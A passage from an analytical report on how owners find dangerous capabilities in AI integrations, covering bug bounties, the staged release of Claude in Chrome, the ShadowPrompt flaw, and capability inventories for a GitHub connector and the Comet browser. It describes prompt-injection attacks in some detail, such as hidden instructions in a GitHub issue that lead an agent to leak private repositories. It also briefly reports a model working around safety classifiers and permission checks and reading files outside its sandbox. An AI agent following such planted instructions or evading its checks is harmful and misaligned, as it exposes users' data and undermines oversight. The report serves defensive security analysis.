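Piao and colleagues also recorded companies' reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight said the flaws lacked demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said researchers could not reliably reproduce the problem, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch it. OpenAI, for example, argued that problems with a model's behaviour are a poor fit for bounties because they are not separate faults that engineers can fix directly. Google said in its policy that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" and sent such reports to a different channel.

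Bug bounty programs have good reason to require a working attack. An assistant that reads a company's mail can misuse what it reads, and no vendor can remove that risk without removing the feature. If programs paid for every report of a broad permission, researchers could earn money by copying the product's documentation. Requiring a working attack gives reviewers something definite to check and limits rewards to people who have shown that the danger is real.

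The same demand excludes much of what an owner would want to know before an attack, because excess capability often consists of features that work as intended. Google first dismissed Leon's report about the API keys as describing intended behavior, and a less persistent researcher, or one without a company's backing, might have given up.

Researchers also cannot always obtain proof lawfully. To show that a Google key exposed private documents, Leon would have had to open a stranger's files. Oyama and colleagues describe a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. Reviewers closed the reports as "informative" (acknowledged but unpaid) because GitGuardian had not shown that an attacker could exploit the keys. To show that, it would have had to attack the systems the keys protected.

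A company could address this by accepting a demonstration on a test account or by confirming the last step itself. Some policies already allow for unusual cases. Hugging Face states that its list of flaws is not exhaustive, and the travel company Priceline reviews AI reports case by case.

### The flood of machine-written reports

Reviewers have become less able to be generous because language models make reports easy to write. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Its reviewers had already been spending most of their time on reports they would reject. An AI system now analyses each report for about $2 before a person makes the decision. In tests on 764 old reports, the system agreed with human reviewers 85% of the time.

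From 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bug bounty programme, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Google blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and promised an update in early 2027. It had already warned in March of a surge in AI-generated reports, some describing bugs that didn't exist, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). But invalid reports are an old problem. On an undated page, Google estimates that about 90% of the submissions it receives have little or no practical significance for security.

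The quality of these reports is changing quickly. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026, when fewer than 5% of reports described a confirmed vulnerability. *Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu et al., 2026) reports that the share had recovered to around 16% by April. Curl's founder writes in *The pressure* (2026) that the "AI slop" of earlier months had given way to "high quality chaos" by about March. Better models may explain the improvement, but so may the end of the bounty, because people no longer had a reason to submit junk in the hope of a reward.

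Liu and colleagues studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, most of them about ordinary bugs rather than security. AI was involved in 0.7% of reports in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among AI-involved reports that maintainers had ruled on, the share judged valid rose by almost five percentage points a quarter. Reports in which AI had helped to reproduce the bug had 2.25 times the odds of being valid, enough to raise a 50% chance to 69%. AI help with writing the report made no such difference. Maintainers rejected 24% of the AI-generated reproductions they assessed, compared with 5% of others, so a reproduction still needs checking.

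Many platforms and companies have responded by making it harder to take part. Oyama and colleagues list required proofs of concept, deposits that researchers lose if they submit spam, limits on the number of reports, and bans on newcomers. These rules reduce review work, but they also discourage some capable researchers. They don't affect attackers, who never use the platform.

Oyama and colleagues model this trade-off as a race between researchers and attackers to find the same severe flaws. In their main example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reviewing reports costs nothing, the company's expected costs rise from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units, because attackers win the race more often. If reviewing does cost something, receiving fewer reports saves money, and the two effects cancel when the review burden is about 0.21. Oyama and colleagues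 acknowledge that nobody can look up a real company's burden on this scale. The more useful result is that the break-even point rises with the cost of a breach, so strict rules are most likely to harm the companies that would lose the most from one. This assumes that a company leaves its rewards unchanged when the platform tightens the rules.

Requiring proof seems particularly likely to filter out the reports that matter here, because a route through several connected services takes far longer to demonstrate than a known type of flaw on a web page. Automated tools are already good at demonstrating the known types. Williams reports that 78% of the valid findings by autonomous "hackbots" on HackerOne in 2025 were cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser. Routes through several services may be getting quicker to demonstrate too, since Sprague says that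 models can now build attacks that chain several flaws together.

### A form that accepts hazards

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes widening what people can report and who receives the reports. It compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It found that researchers often didn't know where to send a report, that the information requested on forms ranged from 7 to 53 items, and that developers seldom passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

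Their reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, accepts reports of hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to harm, as well as attacks and incidents that have already happened. The form first asks whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, then shows only the questions that apply. Six answers are compulsory. Reporters can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. The system directs child sexual abuse material to specialist authorities instead.

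An unproven capability would fit this form better than it would fit most bounties. Sending one report to many companies could also help when their products share a weakness. For instance, Reprompt's entry point was already known from ChatGPT and Perplexity, and Microsoft might have checked Copilot earlier if it had received a shared report.

The developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted to know both which model a reporter had used and how they had reached it, because the same model may run on a website or inside another company's product. On most existing forms, reporters are asked only for the model's name. For an integration, knowing the model and how it was reached still isn't enough, because the danger may lie in the connected tools and credentials.

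FLARE-AI does not require anyone to read a report, pay for it or fix the flaw. Accepting reports of hazards could also lengthen queues that are already too long, although the structured questions should make each report quicker to sort. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers and improved the wording, but they have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

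### What a count of valid reports can measure

The number of valid reports depends on how many flaws exist, but also on how many people look, what the rules accept and how much the company pays. In its own data, HackerOne examined 68 cases in which a programme cut its rewards by at least 20%. Valid reports fell by an average of 22% over the next 12 weeks, though the products had presumably not become safer. Programmes that had updated their scope within the past six months also received over four times as many submissions as those that had not done so for more than 18 months. Neither comparison had a control group, so other differences between the programmes or periods may explain part of the effect.

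A count of reports is most informative within one programme whose scope, rewards and standard of proof stay the same. Even then, it omits the number of failed attempts, which the Arena contest recorded. Researchers choose what to submit to a bounty, so an absence of reports could mean that many people tried and failed or that nobody tried.

Duplicate reports could help show how many flaws remain undiscovered, but headline figures tend to leave them out because only the first report of a flaw earns money. Suppose one group of researchers finds 20 flaws, another independently finds 30, and 10 flaws are found by both. The second group has found half of the first group's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at around 60. The two groups together have found 40, leaving about 20 undiscovered. This estimate is too low if some flaws are much easier to find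 than others, or if both groups use the same AI model and so tend to notice the same things.

Programmes could also publish how long each flaw existed before it was reported. HackerOne's resolution times apparently start when a report arrives, and neither its figures nor Google's payouts cover the period before that. Engineers who repair a flaw can often identify the change that introduced it, so a company could publish this delay with little extra work. For a capability that nobody had noticed, the delay may be much longer than the 62 days that companies now take, on average, to fix a reported flaw.

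## Claude for Chrome: what a staged release can and cannot find

In staged exposure, the owner first releases an integration to a few users, or with limited powers, and then widens access step by step. The aim is to find problems while they can still do little harm. Unlike most bug bounties, staged exposure begins before most customers have the product.

Anthropic released its browser agent in this way. Claude for Chrome, since renamed Claude in Chrome, is an extension for Google's Chrome browser. It reads web pages, clicks, types and fills in forms with the user's existing logins. It therefore has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: it can read private mail, it opens pages that strangers wrote, and it can send data out by submitting a form or opening a web address.

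The pilot began on 26 August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of Anthropic's paid plans. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes the limits on Claude. Users chose which websites it could access, and Anthropic blocked some categories, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. Claude asked for confirmation before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Users could switch to an experimental autonomous mode that asked less often but kept some safeguards for the most sensitive actions.

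Anthropic had already run its own attacks on the extension, using 123 test cases from 29 scenarios, all in autonomous mode. At first, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email made to look like it came from the user's employer included a request to delete mail for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking. Anthropic then added stricter instructions about sensitive data and began testing classifiers that look for suspicious content. These changes reduced the success rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields that people cannot see, the rate fell from 35.7% to 0%.

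An agent that fails against one attack in nine is a poor candidate for general release, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had vulnerabilities to fix first. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) doubted that fixing them would be enough. Two days earlier he had said he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed", though he credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

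Anthropic wanted the pilot to show what requests people really make, what sites they visit and what malicious content they encounter, which internal tests could not. A thousand users can provide plenty of requests and site visits, but whether they encounter any malicious content depends on how common it is.

### How many attacks 1,000 people meet

Suppose that each pilot user has 20 sessions and that one session in a million contains an attack. The expected number of attacks in the whole pilot is then

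1,000 × 20 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.02.

The pilot has about a 2% chance of including any attack. If attacks succeed 11.2% of the time, the chance that it includes a successful one is about 0.2%. Twenty thousand sessions without a successful attack would therefore be almost no evidence that Claude could resist attacks.

The same pilot is good at finding ordinary failures. If Claude fills in a form wrongly once in 1,000 sessions, users will see this about 20 times. Even a failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has an 86% chance of occurring at least once during the pilot.

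The attack rate here is assumed, and the true rate could be higher. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, 20,000 sessions that each opened one random page would between them encounter injected instructions 0.16 times on average, and many of those instructions would be harmless. Criminals also have little reason to write an attack for a product with 1,000 users, so a pilot may encounter fewer attacks than the finished product will.

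Attacks also come in batches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each campaign reached ten pilot users at once, the average would still be 0.02 attacks, but the chance that the pilot would encounter any campaign would drop to about 0.2%.

Later stages look very different under the same assumptions. The last two rows use installation counts from Koi Security, a company that monitors browser extensions, and Extension Auditor's *Claude Chrome extension security report*. Some of those installations are probably idle.

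| Stage | Users | Sessions, at 20 each | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| First widening, September 2025 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 0.2 |
| March 2026 | 3 million | 60 million | 60 |
| November 2026 | 21 million | 420 million | 420 |

Testers can produce enough attacks to learn from much sooner than ordinary use can. At an 11.2% success rate, 26 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Ordinary use would take about 26 million sessions to produce 26 attacks, and by then millions of people would be exposed to them.

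The pilot limited the damage an undiscovered flaw could cause, since at most 1,000 people were using the extension. This is a good reason to run a pilot even if no one attacks the extension during it.

### From the pilot to general release

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* record how access widened in 2025. The last row comes from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

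| Date | Who had access | Powers added |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max users | Reading, clicking and navigating |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max users | Longer tasks that continue while the user is in another tab |
| 29 September | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs |
| 15 October | No change | Uploading images to websites |
| 24 November | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks, and whole plans carried out after one approval |
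| 18 December | All paid plans | Repeating recorded tasks, and control from other Claude programs |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, no longer as a beta | Automatic approval of actions that a classifier judges safe |

The release notes list new features but not what Anthropic learned at each stage. Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November, citing better results in its own attack tests as one reason. In those tests, an automated attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. It succeeded 1.4% of the time against the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, with improved safeguards.

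The November results also showed that the pilot's safeguards had been weak. In August they had roughly halved the attacks' success rate, but against the new attacker they reduced it by less than a quarter for each of the four models tested. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the rate was 13.8% without safeguards, 10.7% with the original ones and 2.0% with the improved ones.

By August 2026 Anthropic had retired its original test, because no attack in it succeeded against the newest models even without extra safeguards. It replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers:

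| Model | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Best available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Current | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Current | 0.3% |

Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. This is a large improvement on the pilot. But Opus 4.5, which had an attack success rate of 1.4% in November, had a rate about twelve times higher on the new test with the November safeguards. The ratio is rough because the two tests differ in several ways, but stronger attacks are the most likely main reason for the increase. The current rates may look just as optimistic after another year of red-teaming.

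Opus 5's measured attack success rate rose after an outside benchmark built from Gray Swan's competitions added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. When Anthropic released the model, The Decoder reported that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figure in the September system card, which used the expanded benchmark, was 4.8%.

### ShadowPrompt

On 26 December 2025, eight days after the extension reached all paid plans, Oren Yomtov of Koi Security reported a flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne. The flaw let any website give Claude instructions as if the user had typed them, and the user only had to visit the page. In a demonstration, a malicious site obtained lasting access to a Google account's mail, files and contacts. Koi named the flaw ShadowPrompt, and The Hacker News (2026) covered its public disclosure in March.

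Chrome gives each extension a permanent identifier, and the one in Koi's report belongs to Anthropic's official listing in the Chrome Web Store. Extension Auditor still shows the pilot's description under that identifier, including the limit of 1,000 Max subscribers. ShadowPrompt therefore affected the same extension used in the pilot.

The attack combined two mistakes. The extension had a feature for showing new users a demonstration, which let web pages send Claude a task. It accepted tasks from any address ending in claude.ai, on the assumption that Anthropic controlled everything there. One of those addresses hosted software from a supplier, Arkose Labs, for checking whether a visitor is human. An outdated version, still online, let other websites run their own code at that address and so send Claude a task.

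Either mistake would have looked minor to someone unaware of the other. An old human-verification page holds little worth stealing, and the demonstration feature was safe as long as only Anthropic's own pages could use it. Nothing in Koi's account suggests that Anthropic knew about the combination before the report.

Koi does not say when the flaw entered the extension. If it was there from the first day of the pilot, users had it for 122 days before Yomtov reported it. It could also have come with a later update, or when Arkose's component first became available at the trusted address. The pilot could have exposed the flaw only if both mistakes were already present.

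Even then, ordinary pilot users would almost certainly have missed it, because the demonstration feature worked normally and the attack required a web page built for the purpose. A tester could have found it by examining which addresses the extension trusted and what else ran there, as Yomtov did.

Anthropic's published attack tests would probably have missed it too, because they measured whether Claude obeyed instructions hidden in web content. In ShadowPrompt, the extension delivered the attacker's text as the user's own request, so Claude had no reason to distrust its source. A model that scored 0% on those tests could still have carried out the attacker's request. Anthropic has since added a check that compares each action with what the user asked for, but it would presumably have approved the action, because the attacker had written the request.

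Limiting the pilot to invited users may also have kept out people who could have found the flaw. The store description warned that anyone who installed the extension without an invitation could not sign in. Outside researchers could perhaps inspect its code, but they would have had trouble testing a complete attack. Yomtov's report came a month after all Max subscribers got access, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. An owner can avoid this problem by inviting security researchers into the pilot and asking them to attack the product.

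### The same feature after the repair

Anthropic confirmed the report within a day. On 15 January 2026, 20 days after receiving it, the company changed the extension to accept these messages only from claude.ai itself. Arkose repaired its component on 19 February, which protected people who still had an older version of the extension. Koi described only its own demonstration and reported no real attacks.

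The January fix left the demonstration feature in place. In April the security company LayerX reported that another extension in the same browser could still use the feature to give Claude instructions. Anthropic replied that someone else had already reported the problem. LayerX also found a way around Anthropic's next fix.

By July Anthropic had restricted the feature to nine preset tasks. The Hacker News (2026) called this a real improvement, because an outsider could no longer write the instructions. But another extension could still start one of the tasks by faking the user's click. TechRadar reports that Manifold Security told Anthropic about this weakness on 21 May and that it was still present in the version released on 7 July, eight updates later.

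These attacks are harder to carry out than ShadowPrompt because the victim must first have installed a malicious extension. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes research in September that used such extensions to manipulate not only Claude in Chrome but also AI agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

Millions of people were using the extension by the time LayerX examined it. Anthropic could learn from their sessions whether new users understood the demonstration, but not who else could start it.

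### Few users or few powers

An owner can also stage a release by gradually giving the agent more power, even if the number of users stays the same. A browser agent might first only read pages, then write drafts, then send messages after the user confirms them, and finally act without asking.

In a release that gives a few users an agent with full powers, an agent that follows the "mailbox hygiene" email deletes a user's mail, and the agent's owner learns of the deletion if the user complains. In a read-only release, the surrounding software can refuse the deletion and record the agent's request, so the owner sees the failure and the user keeps the mail. This works only if the agent still has a delete function to call, because an agent without one may never try to delete anything.

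Adding one power at a time also reminds testers each time to repeat their attacks and ask what a stranger could now make the agent do. The colleague who enabled Gemini in a project with public map keys had no such reminder. If an attack first works right after the agent gains the power to send messages, testers can be fairly sure that the new power made it possible.

A read-only stage cannot reveal mistakes that require write access, such as sending a reply to the wrong person. It may also be less safe than it sounds, because a browser agent that can open web addresses can send data out through them, as EchoLeak showed with images. The owner would have to restrict which addresses the agent can open. Some dangerous capabilities appear only when an agent has several powers at once, so testers have to retest the whole combination at each stage.

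More users bring more variety, including unusual websites, badly written requests and tasks that the designers never considered. A handful of testers with a read-only agent would miss much of this. The two kinds of staging reveal different problems, so an owner who can accept the delay should use both.

Anthropic let Claude read pages, click and fill in forms from the first day, and changed how much control users had over these actions in stages. At first users approved individual high-risk actions, and from November they could approve a whole plan. Since August 2026 a classifier has approved most actions by default. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Claude still asks before purchases and before sharing personal data.

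Replacing confirmations with a classifier is defensible, since users seem to approve most permission prompts anyway. But users who have to approve every step may notice a strange one and report it, which they probably won't do if they see only the finished work.

Most of the 2025 releases also widened the audience and added powers on the same day. If problems had increased after 24 November, Anthropic would have had to work out whether the larger audience or the scheduled tasks caused the increase. The August 2026 release was easier to interpret in this respect, because the eligible plans stayed the same and the main change was to how Claude obtained approval.

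Companies can roll out the extension in stages themselves. It is off by default on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, and administrators can limit it to approved domains. A company could start with one internal website that holds no confidential data and accepts no text from outsiders, then add sites one at a time and test each new combination.

Anthropic has published some findings from the early stages of a model's release, though not for the browser extension. The system card reports that monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to try to finish users' tasks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. A limited release can reveal this kind of ordinary failure without an attacker. Separately, an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated environment to read files outside it.

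Anthropic could show much more than the feature lists do by publishing similar figures for each stage of Claude in Chrome: the number of sessions, the actions its safeguards blocked, and whether a user, a tester or its own monitoring found each problem. Those figures still would not show how many of the problems an immediate release with the same testing would have found. That would require a comparison with similar agents whose owners released them to everyone at once.

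## Capability inventories: tested on a GitHub connector and the Comet browser

A capability inventory is a maintained record of what an integration can read, change and send, and with which credentials. An owner can write one before release, without waiting for attackers, bounty hunters or users to discover a dangerous capability.

A useful inventory lists every tool, data source, outward channel and credential, with each credential's permission scope. Each entry names a person who can explain why the integration needs the item and gives the date somebody last checked it. The date matters because a credential can gain powers later, as Google's API keys did. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes recording how long each agent is supposed to exist as well, since credentials often outlive the task they were created for.

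Even a complete and accurate record of this kind can leave its reader unaware of what the integration can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes five things an owner can limit: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs a tool, what the agent uses the tool on, how much data comes back, and how much authority the agent passes to its helpers. A list of tools covers only the first.

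### From a list of tools to a count of routes

Suppose an agent has 12 tools. Four of them read content that strangers can write, such as email, three read private data and two can send data out. The remaining three, a calculator for instance, do none of these things. To steal data, an attacker needs one tool from each of the first three groups, which correspond to the parts of the lethal trifecta. The number of dangerous routes is therefore

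4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

If a colleague connects one more tool that can send data out, the list grows by one line, but the number of routes rises from 24 to 36 (4 × 3 × 3) because the new tool can combine with each of the 12 pairings of an outside source and a private one. A reviewer who asks only whether the new tool is safe on its own will probably approve it.

An owner can use the same multiplication to compare fixes. Removing one of the four tools that read outside content leaves 18 routes, while removing both outward tools leaves none, even though the list still has ten lines.

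The calculation assumes that each tool belongs to at most one group. If one of the three supposedly harmless tools can run any command on the computer, it belongs to all three groups, and the count rises to 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 though the list is unchanged. The count also doesn't measure how likely an attack is, and an attacker needs only one working route.

Invariant Labs (2025), a security company that Snyk had recently bought, automated this kind of reasoning as "toxic flow analysis". The company argues that an owner has to consider every combination of tools, because an agent may choose any of them while running. Twelve tools can form 4,096 combinations, too many to review by hand. The software builds a graph of the tools and marks how far each one's content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out. It then looks for dangerous sequences and scores them. Snyk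 Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) adds that the method can also use data recorded from agents in production. In *Toxic flow analysis for AI*, the consultancy Thoughtworks considers the technique promising but still at an early stage.

Usually only the person who combines the tools can do this analysis. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, sorted the tools of 1,360 MCP servers into the same three groups. They found at least one such tool on 370 servers, but all three kinds on only two. Even with a perfect inventory of its own server, almost no vendor would see a complete route. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* proposes a similar analysis across a company's agents at the design stage, to identify combinations that need an approval step or narrower permissions.

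### The GitHub connector

GitHub offers an MCP server that lets an agent read and change a user's repositories. In May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* described how an outsider could use it to obtain private material. The attacker opens an issue containing hidden instructions in one of the user's public repositories, which anyone can do. When the user asks the agent to look at the open issues, the agent reads the instructions and fetches material from the private repositories. It then puts this material into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository, where anyone can read it.

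Invariant demonstrated the attack with Claude 4 Opus on repositories it had set up for the purpose. The agent disclosed the user's salary, plan to move to South America and the names of private projects.

The attack did not use a bug in the connector. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private repositories because the connector worked with the user's account. One token covered both public and private repositories. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison pointed out that this single connector supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

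About 14,000 GitHub users had already starred the connector, and anyone who installed it had everything needed to foresee the attack. But ordinary use would not have revealed the attack route, because genuine issues describe bugs and an agent asked about a public repository has no reason to open a private one. Invariant found the route with its own analyser and does not say how long the route had been open.

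An owner could have learned different amounts from different records:

| Record | What the owner would have seen |
|---|---|
| Tool names | About 40 tools, 16 of which can write |
| Credential and permission scope | One token that works in every repository, public or private |
| Data sources and outward channels | Strangers can write issues in public repositories, and anyone can read pull requests there |
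| Flow analysis | An issue written by a stranger can lead the agent to copy a private file into a public pull request |

The tool counts come from Parkinson and colleagues and are for a common type of GitHub token. Nothing in the first row looks alarming, because coding assistants are meant to read issues and open pull requests. A careful reader could work out the attack from the second and third rows, but would have to think of combining them, a step that flow analysis makes routine.

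An analysis based on tool names would still miss part of the problem, because the same tool reads both public and private files. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which a banking agent has to update the user's rent payment. Instructions hidden in a file direct it to use the same tool to redirect another payment to the attacker. The two tool calls differ only in their arguments.

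For the GitHub connector, it is therefore better to count each tool together with the repository it acts on. Take a user with 10 public and 40 private repositories, and suppose the agent has one tool for reading issues, one for reading files and one for opening pull requests. The number of routes is

10 × 40 × 10 = 4,000.

If the user makes one of the private repositories public, the number becomes 11 × 39 × 11 = 4,719. An inventory that lists only tools and credentials would not change, because none have been added. A token limited to one repository leaves no route from a private repository to a public one.

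Invariant recommended limiting agents to the repositories they need, and suggested a rule that allows only one repository per session. The rule would stop this attack without requiring a new token for every task, but it would block legitimate work that spans two repositories. Invariant sold software for enforcing such rules. Claude Desktop, the program used in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant noted that many users choose "always allow".

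In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the connector would check for passwords, keys and similar secrets in tool calls involving public repositories. This protects an access key that an agent tries to paste into a pull request, but it would not protect a salary or a page of private code. More than a year after Invariant's report, the GitLost attack on another GitHub product again leaked private material through a public comment.

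### How accurate the analysis is

Invariant's announcement contains no accuracy figures for its analyser, but two academic teams have measured similar methods.

Zhao and colleagues had a language model read the descriptions of 12,230 tools and assign the tools to the three groups. Human reviewers agreed with 85.5% of the labels it assigned (its precision), and it found 98.0% of the labels they considered correct (its recall). The true recall may be lower, because the reviewers saw the model's answer and reasoning before deciding.

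The team then tried out the tools and confirmed that 1,062 of the 5,666 that looked risky from their descriptions had one of the three capabilities. The rest could still be harmful, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers could not easily obtain, and several others did not run reliably.

Zhao and colleagues also built ten complete attack routes from popular tools and tried each one ten times in the coding tool Cursor, with automatic approval switched on. Private data leaked in 36 of the 100 trials. The most successful route worked eight times. One route, which combined a web scraper, a work planner and a service for cataloguing music, never worked, probably because its tools were so unrelated.

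The choice of model mattered too. In a separate test of one route, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attack, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the data out in most trials. Because a count of routes covers only what an agent could do if it followed a stranger's instructions, an owner still needs red-teaming to estimate how often it would follow them.

The second study, *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), looked for dangerous combinations of tools within single MCP servers. Its software, SCAN-MCP, extracts the code behind each tool and has a language model summarise what the tool takes in and what it affects. For every pair of tools, the model then judges whether one could supply something the other uses, such as a file. Fixed rules discard implausible chains.

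One server in the study had a tool that ran commands but refused dangerous ones, and another that wrote files. The first tool checked only the command it received, not the contents of any file the command would run. An attacker could use the second tool to write the forbidden operation to a file, then use the first to run it. A reviewer who examined each tool separately would have seen a sensible safeguard and an ordinary function.

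On a sample of 100 servers, SCAN-MCP reported 20 such chains, and analysts reproduced 19 of them in an isolated environment. When they used only the last tool in each chain, the harmful effect never appeared. Three scanners that examine tools one at a time reported none of the chains, and neither did SCAN-MCP with its comparison of tools switched off. This is the best evidence so far that analyzing combinations of tools finds problems that reviewing each entry separately misses.

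With only 20 reports in the sample, the true precision could be as low as 75%. The share of dangerous chains that the software finds is also unknown. When Zha and colleagues removed its filters, it produced 519 reports of all kinds instead of 150, and analysts confirmed eight further chains. The normal version had therefore found at most 19 of 27 chains, or about 70%.

SCAN-MCP also does not check for chains that cross between servers, which are the usual form of the trifecta in Zhao and colleagues' data. An empty report from such a tool therefore does not mean that there are no routes.

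### Comet's hidden extensions

Comet is a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, with a built-in agent that works through two preinstalled extensions. According to *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, by the browser security company SquareX, neither extension appeared in the browser's list of extensions, and users could not disable them. SquareX also found an interface through which one of the extensions could run commands on the user's computer. Browsers normally prevent this so that web pages cannot start programs on the computer.

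The extensions communicated only with pages under perplexity.ai, so an attacker would have had to run code on one of those pages, intercept the traffic or replace an extension. SquareX demonstrated the last method. It installed an extension that impersonated one of Perplexity's and used it to run ransomware.

Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* reports that SquareX notified Perplexity on 4 November 2025 and published its findings on 19 November. Perplexity then disabled the interface in an unannounced update. SquareX had no evidence that Perplexity was misusing the interface and did not say how long it had been in the browser.

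In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*, Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer called SquareX's report "entirely false" and said this was the second time SquareX had presented false research. Dwyer objected that a person, not Comet's assistant, had to turn on developer mode and manually install the malware.

Dwyer also called it "categorically false" that Comet does not obtain consent for access to the computer. Perplexity said that users set up local MCP servers themselves, specify the command to run, and must confirm any further command. It said the interface SquareX called hidden was simply how Comet runs these servers. Dwyer added that SquareX had never submitted a proper report, but had sent a link to a Google document that Perplexity could not open and had not answered a request for access.

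SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability* reports that Perplexity called the scenario "contrived" and said it knew of no attacks on Comet users. The company said any risk was that someone might trick an employee with access to the production system into loading malware. It told Help Net Security that every technology company faces this risk and that SquareX knew nothing about Perplexity's internal safeguards. Perplexity said it had disabled the interface out of an "abundance of caution", because the publicity would lead people to try their own attacks.

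SquareX replied that it had never claimed the assistant installed the extension. It had used an extension so that it could show what the interface allowed without having to break into Perplexity. It thought a real attacker would more likely exploit a flaw in one of Perplexity's web pages or intercept network traffic, since both require less from the user. Its main concern was that the interface had so much power over the computer without explicit permission and with no way to switch it off.

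Nishant Sharma, SquareX's head of security research, told Help Net Security that the researchers had not installed a local MCP server, given additional consent or specified any MCP command. He said that before the update, the attack worked on every Comet browser on Mac and Windows without further configuration. SquareX told TechRadar that three outside researchers had repeated the attack and that SquareX had received no response to its report. It called the update "excellent news" for security.

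The companies' accounts differ partly because Perplexity described how people were supposed to use the interface, while SquareX described how someone could get around that. Users may well have had to approve each command on the normal path while an impostor extension bypassed the approval step. Perplexity confirmed that Comet could run local commands, and none of these reports quotes it as denying that the extensions were missing from the list. The demonstration is good evidence of what Comet could do but much weaker evidence of how likely an attack was. SquareX sells browser protection and is the only source for the claim that others repeated the attack.

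### Functions that nobody declared

An administrator who compiled an inventory from Comet's list of extensions would have missed both of these. Flow analysis would not have corrected the omission, because it starts from the known tools. In the earlier example, if a tool that runs commands is unlisted, the calculated number of routes stays at 24 when there are actually more. Similarly, anyone who listed only the credentials they had deliberately given PocketOS's agent would have missed the token it found.

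Perplexity's engineers knew about the interface, so the simplest remedy would have been for the company to publish an inventory. Without one, an owner has to examine the software. *AgentBound* (2025) tested a program that automatically lists an MCP server's capabilities. The program's lists matched lists written by people on 787 of 816 entries, or 96%. But the 29 mismatches were spread over 20 of the 48 servers, so only 28 lists matched completely. That count matters more to an owner than the 96%, because a single missing entry can lead to harm.

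Another way is to run the software in isolation and watch what it does. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports a small test in which this identified all seven JavaScript servers that code analysis had missed. But a trial run shows only the functions that something triggers. Somebody who used Comet in isolation to read the news might never have seen it run a local command.

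Software can also enforce the list. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) compares phone apps with agent skills, such as those in the FORTIS benchmark. A phone app cannot use a permission it has not requested, so developers tended to request too many. A skill can list the tools it uses, but the list does not restrict it, so the skill can reach far more than it declares. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 of them, or about 10%.

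When software enforces the list, a function that was left off it stops working, and somebody notices and adds it. For example, a browser's owner could block it from starting other programs and see what breaks. This would probably cause some inconvenience, but it would limit hidden functions without anyone having to find them first.

If none of this is practical, the inventory should at least distinguish "no" from "unknown", so that nobody mistakes an empty field for evidence of safety. An owner who has not checked whether a browser can run local commands should plan as if it can. David C gives the same advice about prompt injection.

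### How much goes unrecorded

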